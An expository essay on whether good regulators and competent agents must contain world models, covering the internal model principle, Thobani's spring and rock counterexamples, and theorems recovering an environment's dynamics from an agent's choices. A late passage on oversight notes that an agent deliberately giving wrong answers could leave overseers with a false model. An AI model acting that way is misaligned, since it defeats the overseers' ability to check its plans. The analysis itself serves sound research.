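Wentworth's version establishes the correlation claim for an internal state as well as for behaviour. Anyone who knows the code can recover from M all the information about S that the evidence contained. One comment on the post points out that the code is not in M. If the frost controller's memory values are 1, 2 and 3, an engineer has to observe how the controller treats each crop to learn that 2 means a chance of frost between 50 and 70 per cent. Overwriting a 1 with a 3 would also make the controller leave the heater off, as it would under thick cloud. The memory therefore guides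 action, just as the table robot's room reading does.

That still doesn't establish the structure claim, because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 need not have parts or relations that mirror anything in the weather. A table with six lines, one for each combination of memory value and crop, satisfies all of Wentworth's conditions. The planning claim doesn't follow from them either, since looking up a line in the table doesn't involve comparing what would happen with and without heating.

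Virgo and colleagues' theorem yields the correlation claim only when the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's state. Then an observer who knows that the pair is in K can narrow down the environment by inspecting the agent. The observer learns nothing more by inspecting the doorstop. An alignment argument that needs a model that engineers can edit, or a process that compares plans, therefore needs another source for that premise. One candidate is the internal model principle from control theory, which requires a controller to reproduce the dynamics of the disturbances it cancels. Theorems about agents with multi-step goals are another.

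## The internal model principle in control theory

Conant and Ashby's regulator receives the state of the system directly. Many real controllers receive less information. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room but not the sunshine and draughts that change it. According to the internal model principle, a controller that receives only the error (the gap between the result and the target) can completely remove a lasting disturbance only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

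Francis and Wonham proved the principle in 1976 for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) quotes the original statement, which requires feedback of the regulated variable and "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure" of the outside signals.

### A controller that stores the disturbance

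Let y be the number of degrees by which a greenhouse is too warm. The sun adds heat at a rate d, the controller adds heat at a rate u (negative for cooling), and the excess escapes through the glass:

dy/dt = −y + u + d.

Suppose d is constant at 3. Without a controller, the greenhouse settles 3 degrees too warm. A controller that cools in proportion to the error, u = −ky, leaves it 3/(1 + k) degrees too warm. This error is 0.3 degrees for k = 9 and 0.1 for k = 29. It never reaches zero, because the cooling would stop if it did.

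An integral controller instead keeps a running total of the error, x, and cools by that amount:

dx/dt = y,  u = −x.

If x and y both start at zero, the greenhouse warms by about 1.6 degrees at first, and x grows for as long as the greenhouse is too warm. The system can come to rest only when x stops changing, which requires the error y to be 0. The first equation then becomes 0 = −x + 3, so x settles at 3, and the controller has stored the size of the disturbance without ever measuring it.

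A constant disturbance obeys dd/dt = 0. Once the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same rule, dx/dt = 0. The integrator then holds its value without further input, so it can keep cancelling a disturbance that no longer affects the thermometer. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives the integrator as the familiar example of an internal model, since integrators are standard in industrial controllers.

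### Disturbances that change

Now suppose the sun's heat varies as d = 3 sin t. To keep the error at zero, the controller has to keep producing u = −3 sin t while its input is zero. An integrator with zero input can only produce a constant. With the integral controller, the temperature settles into y = 3 sin t, a swing of 3 degrees either way, which is worse than the 2.1 degrees without a controller.

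The controller needs a part that oscillates by itself at the frequency of the disturbance. Two equations generate the disturbance, with d = w₁:

dw₁/dt = w₂,  dw₂/dt = −w₁.

The following controller cancels it:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + y,  dx₂/dt = −x₁,  u = −x₁.

These are the same two equations, with the error added to the first. The error adjusts the oscillator until its amplitude and phase are right. Then x₁ = 3 sin t, the error is zero, and the oscillator keeps oscillating without it.

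The copy is specific to one kind of disturbance. Against constant sunshine of 3, this controller doesn't help, and the greenhouse stays 3 degrees too warm. If the disturbance oscillates ten per cent faster than the controller, the temperature keeps swinging by about 0.7 degrees. Bin and colleagues note that the classic linear designs tolerate errors in the model of the plant (the system being controlled) but not in the model of the disturbance's dynamics. Engineers later developed adaptive methods for that problem.

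*The Internal Model Principle* (Żak, 2018) gives the general rule for a controller that must follow a moving target. The Laplace transform turns a signal into a ratio of polynomials in a variable s, such as 1/s for a constant, 1/(s² + 1) for the sine wave above and 1/s² for a steady ramp. It also describes the plant and the controller by such ratios. For signals that do not die away, the error goes to zero exactly when the closed loop is stable and the denominator of the target signal is a factor of the plant's denominator multiplied by the controller's. In Żak's example, an integrator follows a constant target perfectly but stays 2 units behind a ramp. Two integrators in a row supply the missing factor, but they make that loop unstable and the error grows. A controller can therefore contain the right model and still fail.

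The rule also allows the plant to supply the model. The level in a water tank integrates the inflow, so a controller with no memory can bring it to a constant target by opening the valve in proportion to the shortfall. The tank's perfect performance therefore does not show that the controller contains an integrator.

### Why the plant has to vary

An engineer could avoid both feedback and storage by installing a light sensor that measures d and setting u = −d. This works as long as the cooler performs as specified, but if it delivers only 90 per cent of the cooling requested, the greenhouse stays 0.3 degrees too warm. The integral controller instead raises x to 3.33 and brings the error back to zero. Francis and Wonham's theorem therefore concerns regulation that stays perfect when the plant changes.

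The new value of x also shows that the controller stores the command needed to cancel the disturbance. An engineer who read x as the sun's heat would overestimate that heat by 11 per cent. Bin and colleagues likewise describe the internal model as a model of the input that keeps the error at zero. The difference between the command and the disturbance matters more in nonlinear plants. If a cooler does not respond in proportion to strong commands, cancelling a pure sine wave takes a command that also contains other frequencies, which the controller has to generate.

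### The abstract version

Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, replaced the linear equations with abstract automata, and a later textbook by Wonham and Cai restates the result. The 2018 version uses only sets and functions. A function α takes the whole system (environment, plant and controller) from one state to the next. A function γ picks out the controller's part of the state, and K is the set of states in which the error is zero.

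For example, suppose the weather repeats a fixed cycle of morning, afternoon and night, and each needs a different heater setting. The controller's memory holds 1, 2 or 3, which produce the right settings for morning, afternoon and night respectively. If the temperature is on target, the memory moves to the next number. If not, it keeps the same number for another step. A controller that starts on 1 in the afternoon stays on 1 until morning, and its settings are right from then on.

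Wonham makes four assumptions. *Internal stability* means that the environment's state eventually determines the states of the plant and the controller. *Perfect regulation* means that the system eventually stays in K. *Error feedback* means that while the system is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its current one. *Detectability* means that the controller's sequence of states from a given moment on is enough to work out the environment's state at that moment.

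It follows that a single rule α_C governs the controller while the error is zero, with

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)).

In other words, advancing the controller alone gives the same result as advancing the whole system and then looking at the controller. It also follows that each environment state corresponds to a different controller state. In the example, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 is a faithful copy of morning → afternoon → night → morning.

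We can prove by contradiction that the map is one-to-one. Suppose afternoon and night both corresponded to memory value 2. The controller runs by itself, so it would go through the same sequence after either of them, and nobody could tell from that sequence whether it had been afternoon or night, which contradicts detectability.

### How much the assumptions contain

The premises already contain most of the conclusion. Error feedback and perfect regulation together mean that the controller eventually runs by itself. Internal stability makes the controller's state a function of the environment's state, and detectability makes the environment's state recoverable from the controller's history. As Thobani points out, the proof only has to add that this function is one-to-one, so that a single controller state is as informative as the whole history.

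The controller that always runs the groundwater pump never changes state, so it fails detectability and the theorem does not apply to it. Wonham remarks that one could drop the detectability assumption by replacing the environment with its "observable factor", which merges any states that the controller's history cannot distinguish. For the pump controller, the resulting environment has only one state, so the controller's single state models it perfectly. The abstract theorem therefore cannot show that good regulators carry information about their environment.

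Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question two other assumptions. They call error feedback a strong requirement because many controllers violate it. For example, a controller that has to keep a noisy temperature within a margin must keep reacting to the noise even though the temperature is always acceptable. They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Suppose the greenhouse controller counted to six, with 4, 5 and 6 producing the same settings as 1, 2 and 3. It would regulate just as well, but morning would correspond to 1 on one day and 4 on the next. Without this assumption, they still prove that the controller models the whole system, but that system includes the controller itself.

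Wonham can derive error feedback from robustness instead of assuming it. If regulation stays perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the environment and the plant, the controller's next state cannot depend on anything those changes alter, so it can depend only on the controller's present state. Wonham still assumes detectability, now for each of these changes.

The linear theorem is better evidence that performance requires structure, because it derives the copy from perfect and robust regulation. Biologists also use the principle to infer structure from performance. Bin and colleagues mention the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to adapt to sudden changes in the concentration of a chemical in order to swim towards its source, and they suggest that scientists can use such theorems to work out what mechanisms to look for. But the linear theorem applies only if the error vanishes. The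 proportional controller with k = 29 has no memory and still removes 97 per cent of a constant error of any size, so a controller can perform almost perfectly without the model that perfect performance requires.

### Comparison with the good regulator theorem

| | Good regulator theorem | Internal model principle, abstract version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One action for one state | A sequence of states |
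| Environment | Random, with fixed probabilities | Changes by a fixed rule, without chance |
| Input to the regulator | The state itself | The error, and nothing once it is zero |
| Success | The least possible entropy in the outcome | The outcome is eventually always on target |
| Map from environment to regulator | Any function, including a constant | One-to-one |
| Meaning of "model" | The action is a function of the state | The controller's states change in step with the environment's |

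The internal model principle uses a stronger notion of a model than Conant and Ashby's theorem does. Conant and Ashby's model is a rule for responding to each state and doesn't include which state comes next, whereas Wonham's copies the order of events. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, which considers whether the principle could serve as a selection theorem for agents, describes a trade-off in which neither theorem covers a system that both responds to its environment and models how it changes. Regulators in the style of Conant and Ashby only do the first, and Wonham's controllers only do the second.

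### A spring and a rock

Thobani objects that even the stronger notion of a model applies to things that contain no model. Anything that satisfies this notion also satisfies Conant and Ashby's, so a counterexample to it counts against both theorems.

One counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The terrain under the front wheel is the environment, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The state of the terrain is its height H and the change in height ΔH over the next step. Thobani stipulates that ΔH halves at each step and becomes zero once it has fallen below 0.1. For example, a slope that starts with H = 0 and ΔH = 0.8 passes through heights of 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and levels off at 1.55. Regulation counts as perfect when the bicycle is level.

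Thobani assumes that the height fixes the force on the spring and that the force fixes its length, with a different length for each height. The spring's length and change of length then follow the terrain one-to-one, and all four of Wonham's assumptions hold. But the spring makes no predictions, and its state corresponds to the terrain only because the terrain keeps pushing on it.

Thobani's example is physically doubtful, because a real spring carries the same weight on any level ground and so returns to the same length. A barometer on the handlebars would work better, since its reading depends on height. The barometer would do nothing to keep the bicycle level, but neither does the spring, because the ground flattens out by itself. Both examples are possible because the theorem never requires the controller to affect anything, a gap that *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*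 identifies.

The other counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves, while a low first wave drags it down to the seabed for good. The rock also contains a clock, such as a pattern of radioactive emissions, that is in a new state at every moment. The rock's state is thus a pair (i, j), where i gives the time and j records the first wave.

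Time and starting point together determine the state of any environment without chance. Thobani therefore groups the states of the rock by what the waves are doing when each of them occurs. If E(t) is the wave at time t after one first wave and E′(t′) the wave at time t′ after another, then

(i(t), j) ~ (i(t′), j′) if and only if E(t) = E′(t′).

If the waves are numbered from 0, one group contains "on the beach" at every even time and "on the seabed" at every odd time. This group always occurs with a high wave, and the other always occurs with a low wave. The groups therefore correspond one-to-one with the waves and alternate as the waves do, so by Wonham's criteria the rock contains a model of the waves. The same construction works for any environment that changes by a fixed rule, as long as the object has a clock and a record of the environment's initial state.

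Thobani considers whether a person could use the rock as a model, and replies that there may be no way to tell which group the rock is in without looking at the waves. A list of the clock states in each group would be infinitely long. This reply is not convincing for alternating waves, because anyone who can read the clock can just check whether the time is even. It is more convincing for a complicated environment, where the rule for sorting the rock's states would have to compute what the environment does. The model would then be in the rule and not in the rock.

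### Does running offline make the difference?

A defender of the principle could require that the environment has no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. The controller would then have to keep tracking the environment with its inputs disconnected. This excludes the spring, which does not follow the road when the bicycle is on a workshop stand. It does not exclude the rock, because no wave touches it after the first, or the two clocks in *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. The clocks agree and run independently, but neither is a model of the other in any causal sense, since moving the hands of one leaves the other unchanged.

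Thobani adds that people who cite the principle as evidence that the brain contains models would first have to show that the brain meets the stricter requirement. Requiring complete independence would also exclude the controllers the principle is about, because an error signal corrects them whenever they drift.

Thobani proposes that the missing condition is use. The variables of a model should make predictions about the target, and the system's use of those predictions should help explain its success. The rock fails this condition. If someone carried it from the beach to the seabed, its state would correspond to the wrong wave from then on, and nothing would work any worse as a result.

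The oscillating greenhouse controller gives a different result. If an engineer disconnects its thermometer once the error is zero, the oscillator continues to produce 3 sin t and the greenhouse stays on target. If the engineer then shifts the oscillator by half a cycle, the controller heats when it should cool, and the temperature swings by 4.2 degrees either way, twice as far as with no controller. The controller runs offline, and its success depends on the match between its internal state and the disturbance. Realists about representation require this dependence when they ask for an exploited correspondence.

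Thobani also holds that a genuine model must represent its target, but this experiment distinguishes the oscillator from the rock whether or not x₁ represents the sun.

### Beliefs that ignore the evidence

Baltieri and colleagues ask whether control theorists mean the same thing by "internal model" as cognitive scientists who describe the brain as a Bayesian reasoner. Like Virgo and colleagues, they attribute beliefs to the controller. If ν is the map that takes each state of the environment to a state of the controller, the belief that goes with state m is that the environment is in one of the states

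{ e : ν(e) = m }.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently as the controller and the environment change state. An observer can therefore interpret any controller that has an internal model in the control theorists' sense as a *Bayesian filter*, a procedure that updates beliefs about a changing hidden state as observations arrive.

But it is a filter that ignores its observations. The greenhouse controller that counts to three "believes" it is afternoon when its memory holds 2, and night one step later, whatever the thermometer shows. Its beliefs also never overlap. A forecaster might think "afternoon or night" after one observation and "night or morning" after another, but a controller of this kind cannot have both beliefs, because each state of the environment belongs to only one of its possible beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control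 theorists' notion of a model is a restricted case of the Bayesian one.

The restriction follows from the assumption that the controller runs by itself once the error is zero. The greenhouse controller reacts to the thermometer before then, while it waits for the weather to catch up, but Wonham's theorem does not describe that phase. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* counts this as a serious shortcoming, since an agent that steers the world out of bad states needs information about those states too. Wonham's kind of controller also cannot stay synchronized with an environment that changes randomly.

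Baltieri and colleagues observe that the "internal" model is a map between two systems, which a theorist defines from outside the systems. The rock example shows how little we can learn about the mechanism from such a map. The oscillator, by contrast, contains two variables that an engineer can find and change.

### Which claim the integrator meets

The integrator meets the correlation claim, since anyone who knows the cooler's strength can calculate the disturbance from x. It also meets the structure claim, since if an engineer overwrites the 3 with a 5, the controller cools as a disturbance of 5 would require, until the error corrects it. But it meets this claim only minimally, because the only relation it copies is that the disturbance stays constant.

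The oscillator is a clearer case. Its two variables drive each other as w₁ and w₂ do. If the disturbance speeds up by ten per cent and an engineer speeds up the oscillator by the same amount, the remaining swing of 0.7 degrees disappears. By editing a relation inside the controller, the engineer has changed its behaviour in the way the new environment requires.

Neither controller plans. Each applies a fixed rule, u = −x or u = −x₁, and never compares possible actions. These copies wouldn't be enough for planning, because the controller's actions don't affect the sun. Predicting the effect of an action would require a model of the greenhouse and its cooler. The principle does not require one, and the integral controller brings the error to zero whether the cooler is strong or weak, without containing a model of the cooler.

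## Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

An agent that plans has to predict the effects of its own actions, but the internal model principle doesn't require a controller to do so. Richens and colleagues try to derive a model that predicts these effects from competence. They prove that if an agent is good at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines the environment's transition function to within a known error. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its first moves can then reconstruct how the environment works without looking inside the agent.

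Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and a policy. Richens and colleagues show how to make the remaining inference, from a policy and its goals to a model.

### Environments, goals and competent agents

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition function never changes. It must also be *communicating*, meaning that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The ring of four rooms is communicating if its doors sometimes stick but never lock for good, but a building with a stairwell that robots can fall into and never leave is not. The agent always knows the current state and always takes the same action given the same goal and history.

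A simple goal specifies which states or actions are acceptable and whether the agent must reach one now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered series of simple goals. For example, a robot might have to go to the office and try the door to the lab, be in the lab at the next step, and eventually return to the lobby. This goal has three sub-goals, so its *depth* is 3. If the door sticks, the robot fails because it isn't in the lab at the next step. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or", and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer.

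The *failure rate* δ is an upper limit on the agent's regret. For every composite goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best policy).

The definition doesn't mention how the agent works or how anyone trained it.

### An either-or question

Suppose the door between the office and the lab opens on 35 per cent of tries, and each try is independent. An investigator who doesn't know this figure can get it from a sufficiently competent robot. She gives the robot a composite goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to go to the office and try the door 20 times. If the robot's first action is to stay where it is, the door must open at most r times for it to succeed. If its first action is to move anticlockwise, the door must open more than r times.

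The first action serves only to choose between the alternatives. There is no deadline, so the robot can reach the office from anywhere afterwards. Its chance of success then depends only on how often the door opens. If X is the number of openings, the chance of at most r openings is

P(X ≤ r) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.35^i × 0.65^(20−i), summed from i = 0 to r,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 tries succeed. Around the middle of the range, the chances are as follows:

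| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | Move anticlockwise |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Move anticlockwise |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | Stay |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | Stay |

The investigator repeats the question with different values of r. An optimal robot bets on "more than r" up to r = 6 and switches to "at most r" at r = 7. The switch happens at the median number of openings, so the investigator estimates the probability of an opening as 7/20, or 0.35. The estimate is exact partly by luck, because an optimal robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.33 and 0.38.

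She can find the switch with five questions by halving the range each time. To recover the whole transition function, she repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. With four rooms and three actions, that makes 48 probabilities.

### The error bound

A less competent robot may choose the less likely alternative, as long as this doesn't lower its chance of success too much. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates from 0.30 to 0.40. It could not switch at 5, because "at most 5" succeeds with probability 0.245, which is less than half the other option's 0.755.

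Richens and colleagues combine this reasoning with a standard limit on how much probability can lie far from the average. They obtain

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate. For P = 0.35, n = 20 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.455/19), or about 0.155.

The n in this formula is the depth of the goal, not the number of tries. Each try uses two sub-goals and the opening action uses one, so a question with 20 tries has depth 41 and a bound of 0.107. A depth of 20 allows only nine tries. The bound is also loose for good agents, as the range from 0.33 to 0.38 shows. Richens and colleagues prove that for large n and small δ the error shrinks faster, as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

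Even an agent that usually fails must carry accurate information about its environment if its failure rate stays the same for goals that involve many tries. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound on the error is 0.34 for 20 tries and 0.034 for 2,000.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opened on only 1 per cent of tries, the bound for an optimal robot and 20 tries would be 0.022, more than twice the probability of the door opening. The robot could behave as if the door never opened and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

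Real agents probably do not keep a fixed failure rate as goals get deeper. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose current state and goal fully determine their actions. They prove that any such agent that is not optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some goal, if goals can be deep enough. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that reaches 90 per cent of the best possible success on one sub-goal reaches about 35 per cent on ten in a row.

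This limits the theorem less than it might seem, because the proof uses only a small set of composite goals. The robot has to do well on the questions about the door but may fail at everything else. Lu and colleagues therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For an optimal agent with 20 tries, they bound the error at 1/42, about 0.024.

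### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They used a simplified question, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the transition function with a low average error. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

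The error depended on how much the agent had learned and on the depth of the questions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, raising the maximum number of repetitions in the questions from 10 to 600 cut the average error from 0.066 to 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, the same change cut it only from 0.171 to 0.155, because these agents had an inaccurate model of the environment and deeper questions recovered that model in more detail.

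Richens and colleagues also point out that if we assume the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, instead of in the real environment, the same procedure returns the agent's model, whether or not that model is true. An investigator therefore has to decide which assumption is safe before she knows whether she has learned about the door or about the robot's beliefs about it.

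Every agent in the experiment was model-based, meaning that it built an explicit model from its random walk and used that model to work out its answers. The procedure had access only to the answers. The results therefore show that it can recover a model from an imperfect agent that has one, but not that agents without an explicit model acquire the same information.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn only the value of each action, meaning the reward they expect to follow from it. In a maze with a single goal, these values give the distance to the goal, so they don't distinguish between two rooms at the same distance and don't determine the layout. Values for other goals can differ between the two rooms. In a small grid world called FourRooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from the values for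 one goal when moves were certain, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. However, their method uses the agent's values, while an observer would see only its choices.

### One-step goals require no model

The bound is uninformative for agents whose goals have depth 1, meaning goals they must reach immediately after their first action, such as "be in the lab or the store at the next step". Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can place any limit on a transition probability from the policy of an agent that is optimal for every such goal.

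To be optimal, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. Suppose a robot can push a door or ram it, and chooses to push. That choice is optimal if pushing works 90 per cent of the time and ramming 10 per cent, but also if both work 50 per cent of the time, or both 1 per cent. For their proof, Richens and colleagues construct environments in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so any optimal one-step policy is consistent with any probability of success from 0 to 1.

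In the question with 20 tries, the robot's first action is free to serve as a signal, which the robot uses to compare success and failure of the same later action. With a one-step goal, the first action is itself the attempt, so the observer learns at most how the available actions rank.

An agent's choices can also fail to reveal the environment's dynamics when it pursues a single goal with many steps. The table robot would keep trying the office–lab door whether it opened on 90 per cent of tries or on 10, so nobody could learn that probability from its rule. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that a policy optimal for one reward doesn't contain full information about the environment, and it measures how much the policy does contain.

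### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the agent never acts at random.

An agent that tossed a coin to choose its first action and then did its best would succeed half the time on every question. No policy can do better than always succeed, so this agent has a failure rate of at most 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, which means the agent must favour the more likely alternative whenever the difference in likelihood is large enough.

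Cifuentes works through an example with P = 0.35, 20 tries and δ = 0.2. The agent must favour the better alternative whenever that alternative's probability exceeds 0.625, so it must prefer "more than r" up to r = 5 and "at most r" from r = 8, but may favour either at 6 and 7. Cifuentes's estimate uses the largest r at which the agent's first action is the one for "more than r" at least as often as the one for "at most r". This r can be 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate lies between 0.25 and 0.35. His error bound is about 0.23, compared with 0.12 for an agent that doesn't randomise and has the same failure rate.

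The second assumption is that the agent can see the state. Cifuentes proves that his result still holds if it can't, even if the robot's sensor gives the same reading in every room. He finds this counterintuitive, and explains it by the test goals having no deadline. A robot that moves at random around a communicating environment will eventually reach the office and try the door as often as necessary. After an informed first choice, the robot can therefore achieve the best possible success by moving at random, and it may never find out that it has succeeded.

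According to Cifuentes, the agent only has to understand the arithmetic for deciding which alternative is more likely. That arithmetic requires the door's probability, but it doesn't require the robot to know where it is or how to get to the office. He suggests that adding a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because wandering would no longer be optimal.

The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of real states. Suppose every room looks the same and the goal is to obtain a certain reading. The best policy then doesn't depend on how the doors behave, so an investigator can't learn anything about the doors from it. A robot whose trainers scored it only by its own camera images would have goals that refer to observations. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an investigator could still recover when observations are informative but incomplete.

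Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Written as a composite goal, "at most 7 openings in 20 tries" joins 137,980 different sequences with "or". Each of his goals joins only two, a run of openings and a run of failures. With P = 0.35, an optimal robot would bet on 8 openings in a row over 20 failures in a row, but it would not bet on 9 openings over the same 20 failures. These two choices place the probability between about 0.346 and 0.365. For optimal agents, and for deterministic agents with a failure rate below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

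Both alternatives, however, are very unlikely. Eight openings in a row have a probability of about 0.00023 and 20 failures about 0.00018, so a robot that learned only from its own successes would almost never get feedback on such a question. Although these goals are simpler to state, it is no more plausible that training would make an agent good at them.

### Interventions and the risk of circularity

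Researchers who study the internals of networks usually support claims about world models with interventions instead. Richens and colleagues warn that treating a consistent response to interventions as proof of a world model "risks circular reasoning".

Their warning relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Assuming that an agent will respond well to interventions on its internal state is, they argue, much the same as assuming that it will adapt to such changes, so anyone who assumes the first has already assumed that the agent has a causal model.

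The objection holds against a proof that assumes the agent responds well, but it is weaker against an experiment that measures the response. When the engineer deletes the office–lab door from a robot's memory, she doesn't have to assume that the robot will go by the store. The map robot takes that route, while the table robot has no such entry to delete, and either result was possible beforehand. She does need to know which route would be right without the door and to choose which part of the memory to call the door. Both affect what she tests, but they don't guarantee that the robot passes.

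The earlier theorem also shows that the later one leaves out causal structure. Suppose the state of a room includes its temperature and the reading on a thermometer, and both change together at each step. The transition function gives the probability of each pair of values, but it almost never determines whether the temperature affects the reading or the reverse. An agent could achieve every goal in the unchanged room without knowing this, but if someone tampered with the thermometer, the agent would need to know it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

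### Which claim the theorem proves

The theorem proves the correlation claim for an agent's behaviour. The information covers the effects of actions as well as the present state, so it is a model of what happens next. This is much more than Conant and Ashby established, since their regulator could take the same action in every state. The result holds whether or not the robot "represents" the door, because the door's probability can be inferred from the robot's choices to within the stated error.

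The structure claim doesn't follow. The investigator builds the model herself from the answers to many questions, and the proof doesn't require the robot to contain an editable part for each door. The robot might store only the answers, and its policy would still contain the same information. Other theorems are needed to establish what an agent's memory must hold.

The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". Cifuentes's wandering robot, for example, could keep a list of the values at which to switch, consult it once and then move at random. Its answers would reveal the whole transition function, even though it never worked out a route.

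Some of the paper's other language goes further. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) called the conference version *General agents need world models*, and the latest version replaces "need" with "contain". In both versions, they present the theorem as showing that an agent that generalises must have *learned* a model. In the latest version, under the heading "No model-free path to general agents", they also argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because learning a model is unavoidable.

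That conclusion is correct if "model-free" means that an agent's policy carries no information about the dynamics. But the term usually means that the agent learns and chooses without a separate component that predicts the next state, and the theorem doesn't rule out such agents. The value-based agents that Letcher and colleagues studied are model-free in this sense, and their values still encoded the environment.

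An agent can also do well without relying on the accuracy of its predictive component. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined agents with built-in networks for predicting the effects of actions. On three simple control tasks, two of the three designs earned high rewards although their predictions went wrong within a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the agents may have taken shortcuts specific to the task, or that the networks for choosing and evaluating actions held the missing information. Both possibilities are consistent with the theorem, which applies to agents with many goals. But an engineer who inspected the component labelled "world model" in such an agent might not find the information the agent uses to choose its actions.

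Several AI safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment, for example to check an agent's plan before it acts, but agents may become capable in areas that people can't model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. They point out that this model would become more accurate as the agent became more competent at long tasks, which would also make the agent more dangerous.

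Richens and colleagues' method could supply probabilities that the overseers don't know, but not states that they haven't thought of, because every question has to specify the states in advance. The number of questions is another obstacle, since even the small environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. The researchers themselves call for algorithms that scale better.

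Competence is the hardest condition to check. To measure an agent's failure rate, overseers have to know how well the best policy would do, which depends on the transition function they are trying to learn. Lu and colleagues' procedure for certifying transitions avoids this problem only by comparing each estimate with a known or separately measured probability. They also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as good. An agent that deliberately gave wrong answers would also violate the theorem's competence assumption, and overseers who relied on its answers could end up with a false model that fits everything it did.

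## From information in behaviour to structure in memory

If a competent agent's choices reveal how its environment works, something inside the agent must contain that information, because the choices come from there. But the information need not be organised as a model, since a manufacturer could store it as a long list of answers.

### A table that satisfies the recovery theorem

Richens and colleagues recover the transition function by asking an agent either-or questions and finding the point at which its answer switches. Suppose a manufacturer knows how often each door in a building opens. She works out the best answer to each of these questions and stores it in its own row of a table in a robot's memory. When the robot receives a question, it finds the row and makes the first move listed there. It then has to reach the right door and keep trying it, so a second table lists the next move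 from each room towards every other room.

This robot answers every question optimally, and an investigator can reconstruct the whole transition function from its answers. But no row in its table stands for a door. If an engineer changes one row, the robot changes its answer to one question but not its answers to the other questions about the same door. The robot meets the theorem's conditions, and the correlation claim is true of it, but the structure claim is not. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* reports that tables are often used as examples of how a system could behave like an agent without being built like one.

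Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of its activations. This is true of the answer table only if we take all the questions together. While the robot answers one question, its working state needs to contain only that question and its answer. The rest of the information stays in unread rows, which would correspond to weights in a neural network. A probe that reads activations during a single task could therefore miss most of what the network's behaviour across all tasks reveals.

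### How large the table has to be

One reply is that such a table would be impossibly large. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a program storing a table with enough entries is longer than one that computes the answers, and that efficient coding doesn't stop the table from growing.

The recovery theorem seems to invite this reply, because its official statement assumes competence at every composite goal up to depth n. According to Cifuentes, the number of such goals grows as

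2^(2^(n|S||A|)),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, the exponent 2^5000 alone has about 1,500 digits. Nobody could build a table with a row for each goal.

The proof, however, uses very few of these goals. Nayebi puts the number on the order of n|A||S|², which for the same environment is 50 × 5 × 400, or 100,000. Each answer is one of two moves, so the table of answers takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. The second table needs only 400 entries. The reply based on size therefore works against a table that covers every goal in the theorem's statement, but not against one that covers only the goals the proof uses.

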